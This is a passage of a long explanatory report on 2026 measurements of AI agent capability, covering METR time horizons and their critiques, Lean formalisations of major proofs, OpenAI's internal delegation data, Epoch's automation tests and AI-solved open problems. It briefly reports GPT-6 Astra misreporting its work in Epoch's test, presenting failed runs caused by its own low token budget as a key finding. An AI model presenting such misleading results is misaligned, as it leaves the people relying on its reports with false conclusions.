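The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had been timed on only five of them, one fewer than before. For the other 26, the time a person would need was estimated. A horizon of 12 hours therefore relied on a small number of tasks and mostly on estimated times.

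In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6's results made that forecast look much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take over eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over ten months of progress even if horizons double every 89 days.

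The ranking of the models is less uncertain than the width of the interval suggests. All the models attempt many of the same tasks, so if the suite is unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ranking can still be right.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. It added no more models before replacing the task suite in November.

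Longer tasks take a lot of work to build and time. If METR wanted four people to attempt each of 30 tasks, and each attempt took 100 hours, the attempts alone would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Newer models might be out before METR could start testing.

METR published its update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continued on verifiable tasks, but models remained weaker where the work depended on judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information,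 reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

The earlier results give some support to these numbers. The increase from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours with Astra's release in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months per doubling. Both estimates are very uncertain and come from different suites, so the close agreement with the reported 3.6 months is partly luck.

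The new figure for Astra, a working week, is more than three times Huxiu's 12 hours. Huxiu's number is the same as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Huxiu may have attached it to the wrong model. Either way, the new figure is the better estimate for Astra, because the old suite had no tasks that long. It is also at the upper end of Cotra's January range. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, which would require at least one more doubling beyond Astra on the same kind of tasks.

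### What the horizon doesn't measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks took the people who did them, though many readers think it means that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a whole piece of code in one go. An agent might therefore complete a 12-hour task in two hours. Running for 12 hours on a task that a person could finish in a few hours would not raise an agent's horizon.

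OpenAI's level 3 also confuses how long a task takes a person with how long the agent works on it, because its "several days" refers to the agent's own time. An agent that finishes a person's week of work in an afternoon has arguably exceeded the description, although it never worked for several days. Human time is the more useful standard here, because if the agent's time counted, running on a slower computer would help a system reach the level.

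A 12-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do all, or even half, of the jobs with shifts of 12 hours or less. METR gives several reasons. An employee knows the organisation, the customers and what went wrong last time, whereas METR's tasks suit a newcomer. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of automatic tests. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

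Horizons also vary widely between subjects. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the horizons differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Within software, horizons are much longer when the instructions are precise. Cotra pointed out in March that agents had already written a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and converted a large game to run on a different system, projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. She put the horizon on such extremely well-specified work at more than 100 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the same generation of models on METR's suite.

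In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work on questions about videos, where the time people needed had little to do with whether models succeeded. A 50% horizon can still be calculated by fitting a curve to such data, but it would mean little, since the model might fail a two-minute question and pass a two-hour one.

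### Are month-long tasks really single tasks?

METR's requirement that a task be coherent becomes harder to meet as tasks get longer. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, although the person handling the graphics will have to keep asking about the rules. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". She argues that a month-long software project can usually be divided, and that a company would often finish sooner by giving the checkout page to one person and the stock system to another.

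If she is right, the horizon could stop mattering beyond a certain length. An agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size if some copies of the model divided up the work and others did the parts. Agents are also cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would, and they could rely on these records because no single agent would remember the whole project.

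Cotra herself doubts that this would work completely. People do better work when they understand the purpose of the whole project, and written instructions rarely capture all of that. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might take two months. Some problems may be impossible to divide, such as a conjecture that a mathematician works on for a year before finding the idea that solves it. Her colleague has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A project that splits easily would then count as short, even if it took many hours of work in total.

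The argument also depends on reliability. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all work, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. The agent would finish the whole project about once in a thousand attempts. If every part had automatic tests, it could retry the parts that failed and finish the project far more often. Dividing a project therefore helps most where someone can check the parts, and for the kind of software work on which METR's measurements are strongest.

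### How errors in human times affect the trend

Mistakes in the human times change the horizons more than the growth rate. If every recorded time were half the true one, correcting the times would double every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. On METR's logarithmic chart, every point would move up by the same distance, so the line through them would keep its slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how far this holds with METR's real data. It allowed for the small number of attempts per task, the people who failed, and the tasks on which nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a person who gives up after a long struggle shows that a task can take longer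 than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

METR's estimate of the growth rate would be too low if it gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR for it.

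### How human time converts into difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, which may not hold even if the times are measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and found that it fails for tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

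Their method uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. An exam board can estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together from a record of who answered what correctly. Here the candidates are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. Once each task has an estimated difficulty, it becomes possible to see how difficulty changes with human time. METR's version is a special case of a more general formula:

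ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it curve, requiring only that it never fall as tasks get longer. Their fuller model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and accounts for how repeated runs tend to give the same result.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both tenfold increases look identical on METR's chart. Perhaps people spend many of the extra minutes reading and looking things up, which adds little difficulty for a language model, but the statistics can't show why the curve flattens.

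To check that the bend wasn't a quirk of the data, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the held-back results. Both their models did better than an improved version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. The gains came mainly from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those systems fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, all the curves are nearly the same.

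This criticism matters more for the history of the trend than for today's models. Measured in human time, progress through the flat range looked faster than the actual growth in ability. The growth is still exponential, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. They found that their estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even where the hours and minutes on its axis are misleading.

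Predicting the trend beyond the old suite is riskier. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily once tasks take people weeks, and the curve could flatten again or become much steeper. If 40-hour and 160-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, perhaps because the longer ones are mostly collections of shorter ones, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from 40 to 160 hours, which METR's chart would show as two doublings. If the longer tasks instead require an ability that the shorter ones don't, such as learning from weeks of experience, the horizon could stall while models kept improving at everything else.

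## Can AI agents do work that would take a person several days?

AI agents can do work that would take a person several days when a computer can check it piece by piece. In September and October 2026, teams of agents finished computer-checked versions of two very long mathematical proofs, one in 11 days and the other in 24. Either would have taken people years. Agents are much less dependable at the everyday work of AI researchers, where many results need a person's judgment. Without help from a person, they complete only about a third of the tasks in this work that would take someone most of a day.

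An agent can run for days without completing work that would take a person days, so running time and work completed need different evidence. The two mathematical projects are well-documented cases of agents running for a long time. The most useful evidence of how much human work agents can complete comes from companies' records of what their own staff ask agents to do.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

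Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Mathematicians leave out steps that an expert can fill in, so a computer can't check such a proof as written. Formalising it means rewriting it in a language a computer can check and supplying every missing step.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalized the theorem "largely autonomously" in 11 days. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

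People did little of the mathematics, but they rescued the project. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, had set out only to see whether Claude could make progress on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the early attempts, the agents proved some results quickly, but as the project grew, they lost track of it and stopped working together effectively. Excluding boilerplate, code from those attempts makes up only about 7% of the finished proof, according to the Chinese news report *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* from 华尔街见闻. The agents recovered when the project moved to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

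*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Prove2Me links each statement in a shared graph to the smaller statements it depends on. Suppose an agent is proving theorem A and finds that it would follow from B and C. The agent writes down B and C precisely, proves that together they imply A, and adds them to the graph. Two other agents can then take B and C, or split them further. Any agent can look up which pieces are unproved and ready for work. Each piece has its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's code.

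Anthropic later repeated the exercise with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or any steering by researchers. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which kept track of it in an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as in the earlier run, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

Anthropic gave the agents in the second run a head start: a one-sentence sketch of the route, 59 milestones toward the theorem, and 47 smaller results that the September agents had already proved. Choosing milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so this run is better evidence that agents can carry out a plan than that they can make one. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

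### How a proof checker catches mistakes

The core of Lean is a program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. An agent that writes an invalid step gets an error message and can try again. A false result therefore can't enter the shared project, where other agents would build on it.

A checker is especially important in a project of this size. If agents had written the 29,500 theorems without one, and each theorem independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would have been about 5% (0.9999^29,500). With a checker, an agent can fail at a theorem 20 times, and only the attempt that works goes into the proof.

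Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one that people meant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean starts by taking any natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. Accidentally making the statement too weak is more dangerous, because an agent could easily prove it.

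Someone therefore has to check the statement and then run the code independently. Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and a comparison program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a 96-core computer that Anthropic lent him. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the proof checks out.

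Buzzard also compares the agents' work with his own project, which has £1 million over five years. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas the agents proved everything. His project also includes adding to Mathlib and writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, so the agents didn't replace all of it. He thinks the formalisation adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since experts already trusted the proof, but he is excited that it shows agents can check thousands of pages of difficult literature.

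### Twenty-four days on the "enormous theorem"

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on a proof about a hundred times as long, that of the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them all, as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

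Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. People were more involved than in Anthropic's project. The agents started from a blueprint of the proof, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. If all 31 had worked every day, they would have put in 744 person-days. That is a small amount of labour for a theorem of this size, but people's involvement makes the project weaker evidence of what agents can do alone.

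The checker also exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were trivial, such as misprints and errors in tables, but 34 departures from the literature were significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong, so Axiom's team had to take a different route; an agent that only paraphrased the literature would have copied the mistake.

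The statement is harder to verify than that of Fermat's Last Theorem because it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib, including most of the sporadic groups. In November Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that they are correct. If a definition had left out a real group, the list would be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

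Both projects ran for days and did work that would take a person years, so they go well beyond the press description of level 3. It is less clear that any agent did a *long task* in METR's sense, meaning one whose parts can't be handed to different people. The theorems depend on each other, but an agent given the exact statement of one can prove it while knowing almost nothing about the rest. Anthropic's first proof averages about 440 lines per theorem. In the second run, 1,000 agents shared roughly two billion output tokens, or two million each, which is only about twice what Epoch AI allows a model for a single FrontierMath question. Most of the agents did a modest amount of work. The difficult long-range part was dividing up the proof and keeping track of it, and this is where the early failures happened.

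### What OpenAI's staff hand over to agents

Most work has no tool that can check results the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform on such work, drawn from tasks its own researchers delegate to them.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its definition of the term sets no success rate, so a system could meet it by completing tasks of a few days only occasionally. The definition also allows for plenty of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This fits the word "intern", since human interns need help too, but few people would call it working independently.

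OpenAI published an update on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The last two rows below come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two rates for each month, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and are not OpenAI's figures.

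| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but their reliability on short tasks improved far less. Within seven months, their unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person most of a day rose from roughly one in eight to one in three. The implied 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the measured range.

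Extending the October curve to longer tasks gives an estimated success rate of about 17% for a task of three working days and 13% for a full week. These estimates are the most direct evidence here on whether an agent can do several days of a researcher's work alone. They suggest that it sometimes can, but not reliably enough to plan around.

Success rates for individual types of task differed widely from the averages. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly involves watching known measurements for known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be correct, run fast on particular hardware, and fit into a large existing system. A laboratory could reasonably leave an agent to monitor a training run overnight and still assign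 an engineer to write the serving code.

### How OpenAI judged success

In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI agent to read the records and classify each task as a success or failure. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate substantially. For example, if the classifier can't decide on 30 of 100 tasks and 46% of the other 70 succeeded, that is 32 successes, and the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain cases probably include many open-ended tasks, where nobody can say definitely whether the result is right, so the published rates may apply best to the clear-cut work that benchmarks already cover.

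The researchers also choose what to delegate, and they have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail at. This raises the success rate compared with a random sample of their work. As agents improve, though, researchers try them on harder tasks. OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, while high-level planning still accounts for a minimal share of what agents write. If the four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the figures understate the improvement.

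A researcher may intervene even when the agent isn't stuck, because the first results have changed the plan or because typing one sentence is quicker than waiting. Counting every task with an intervention as a failure to work alone makes sense for measuring autonomy, but it understates how useful the agents are.

Measuring running time would make agents look far more capable. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds a full day to the total, so three agent-days per human day don't amount to three extra researchers.

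Google's data support the same conclusion. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly speeding up the whole process. Naam used Google's internal results to estimate the length of task at which its agents succeed 80% of the time. His published ratios imply about nine minutes for Google's agents and 12 for OpenAI's. His OpenAI estimate is close to the 16 minutes in the table, which is reassuring because both calculations extrapolate well beyond the data.

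### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI, which maintains many of the benchmarks on which models do best, also tested models on its employees' jobs. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric based on what Epoch expects from its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

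Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

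Without a checker, an AI agent can report false findings. Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No automatic test would have caught the mistake, because the code ran and the numbers were real.

Taste was also a problem. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but cluttered its graph with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

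In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again reported on six models. None met the standard for an employee, not even the new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

That verdict depends partly on how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before publishing the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks the models can do, they will always fail the ones that remain. The standard is also strict, since managers send back many first drafts by good employees. And 11 tasks from one small research organisation can't represent office work in general. Even so, Epoch's staff know what the finished work should look like and are affected by its quality, which makes their judgment more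 informative than a typical benchmark's automated scoring.

### Benchmarks of office work

Several newer benchmarks imitate whole pieces of work while keeping scores that a laboratory can compare.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Ranking the two models by how long they worked would therefore put the lower-scoring one first.

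The ORGWorld benchmark comes closest to testing a full day at work. Agents must complete a simulated nine-hour workday without constant direction, following the organisation's rules as their responsibilities change. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If Fable's failures were independent from day to day, it would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time (0.696⁵).

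| Benchmark | Type of work | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ORGWorld | Simulated nine-hour workdays | 69.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

These scores can't be ranked against each other because each benchmark uses its own scoring method. A 50% score on difficult programming tasks could reflect more ability than 70% on routine computer use. Across these benchmarks, the strongest models complete a large part of realistic work but still fail too often to do it unsupervised.

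Benchmark designers disagree about which jobs to include. Agents' Last Exam is meant to cover the economy broadly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of economic output or from the standard American list of occupations, as Agents' Last Exam does, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of a frontier model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

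That choice makes sense for an investor but not for deciding whether a system has reached a level of general ability, because DeepMind's scale requires competence at most tasks, not only lucrative ones. A model could lead GDPx and still be very bad at running a lettings office. The leading model can be weak even in a field GDPx covers. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but consider it bad at software engineering.

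### Does real work refute METR's chart?

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argues that METR's time horizons are biased towards clear-cut tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark, so they leave out the mess of real jobs. Forecasters then extend the horizons to predict that agents will soon do work that would take a person years. Naam thinks forecasters should instead use the results that OpenAI and Google have now published from inside their own companies.

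METR hasn't measured every model, so he uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict its METR horizon. He then divides this by the horizon implied by the company's internal data, using an 80% success rate for both. For matching models, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. When he instead uses the predicted horizon for the whole frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 and 177. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

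The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because each compares a company's models with a prediction for those same models. They imply predicted horizons of around six and a half hours, which is plausible for GPT-6 Astra. Its 50% horizon is about a working week, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of four to 12 hours, depending on the shape of the curve. A prediction of 26.7 hours is well above that range, so the conversion from index scores probably accounts for a good deal of the most dramatic ratios. Naam responds to the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure, but the objection is strong for those ratios.

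Impossible tasks could also explain part of the gap. METR can remove a broken task from its suite, but researchers often ask for things that can't be done, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke or finding a speed-up that doesn't exist. If a fifth of all requests were like that, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would not measure its ability. If the share were 15%, success on the possible tasks in October would have been 54% in the shorter band and 41% in the longer one. The implied 50% horizon would rise from two and a quarter hours to about three and a half, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to a little over half an hour. The gap would narrow but remain large.

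The two sets of data also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while estimates of how long a task would take an OpenAI researcher may be for someone who already knows the code. In the double-discount example, the newcomer took six times as long as the shop's own programmer. A difference of that size could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap, but the effect could be smaller because estimates like OpenAI's may not always be for someone who knows the code.

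Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also makes the contrast starker. At 50%, OpenAI's implied horizon is two and a quarter hours, about an eighteenth of the working week reported for Astra. That horizon has been doubling about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks but still fast. Naam's claim that real-world progress is far behind the forecasts holds up much better for reliability than for the length of task that agents can sometimes complete.

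After all these corrections, a gap of several times remains, in the direction Naam says. METR's own findings support him, since the agents it tests do worse on messy tasks and on work that depends on judgment. A METR horizon of a week therefore fairly describes what an agent can do with a well-specified, checkable task, but it is a poor guide to how the agent would handle a week of somebody's job.

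The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, and Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on Anthropic's internal use of AI. The public models give little sign of a huge lead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models got the same score in Epoch's October test of real work. Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 14 percentage points on simulated workdays, but a lead of that size is far too small to explain a 33-fold difference. Anthropic's unreleased models could be much stronger, and the company could show this by publishing the same figures as OpenAI.

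## Have models reached the levels defined by invention and by running an organisation?

AI systems have reached OpenAI's level 4 as its short description defines it, "AI that can aid in invention". Between September and November 2026, they solved six famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with varying amounts of human guidance. But people had posed all six, and models still seem poor at deciding which questions are worth answering. Level 5, "AI that can do the work of an organization", looks much further off. Two businesses with AI managers, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, have had trouble finding customers.

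### Six open problems in three months

The first result concerned the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down. A much simpler equation can break down in this way. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 after half a second and 10 after nine-tenths of a second, and at one second it has no value, which is called a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that fluid motion can also develop a singularity in a finite time. Real water never reaches an infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing the fluid accurately before a singularity occurs.

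OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents produced a proof about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The proof hasn't yet won the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding it.

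In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be. It concerns how many times a computer must look at a long string of data to answer a yes-or-no question about it. On specially structured data, a quantum computer can sometimes manage with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. The theorem rules this out for most random data. If the quantum computer needs 100 looks, an ordinary one needs at most some fixed power of 100.

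A quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the data, and its degree is low if the computer reads the data only a few times. The proof rests on the fact that at least one piece of the data noticeably influences such a polynomial, unless the polynomial is nearly constant. An ordinary computer can read that piece, simplify the polynomial and repeat the process until the answer is almost certain. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean verified it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also worked through and understood the proof.

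The most famous of the six is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small however far one counts. For primes below x, it can't exceed about √x · ln(x)/25, which is roughly 550 when x is a million.

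Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both it and a 76,000-line version on his own computer. He also confirmed that the proof covers a more general hypothesis, which has consequences for narrower groups of primes, such as those that end in 7.

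Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The algebraic question had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each has about 2.4 quintillion terms when written out in full. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

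On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which is used to decide, for example, how much of each product a factory should make when labour and materials are limited. Earlier algorithms that were guaranteed to be fast took more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that the number of arithmetic steps it takes depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has.

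The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the disproof has been verified in Lean. The possible plans for the factory form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The popular simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. The counterexample, which Gil Kalai explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), shows that on some shapes even a simplex method that always picked the best next corner would be slow, so a strongly polynomial algorithm has to work some other way.

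### How much of the work the models did

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not where its ideas came from, which matters for a level defined by invention. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing of their work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer.

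OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026). *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company at first said that neither its researchers nor its agents had looked at the pair's private data, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Nobody has shown that the drafts influenced the proof.

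OpenAI says it launched its attempt after hearing on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. That rumour alone could have helped, because knowing that a problem is within reach makes it easier to justify assigning 10,000 agents to it. The episode is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out a large piece of research quickly, but weaker evidence that they can originate one.

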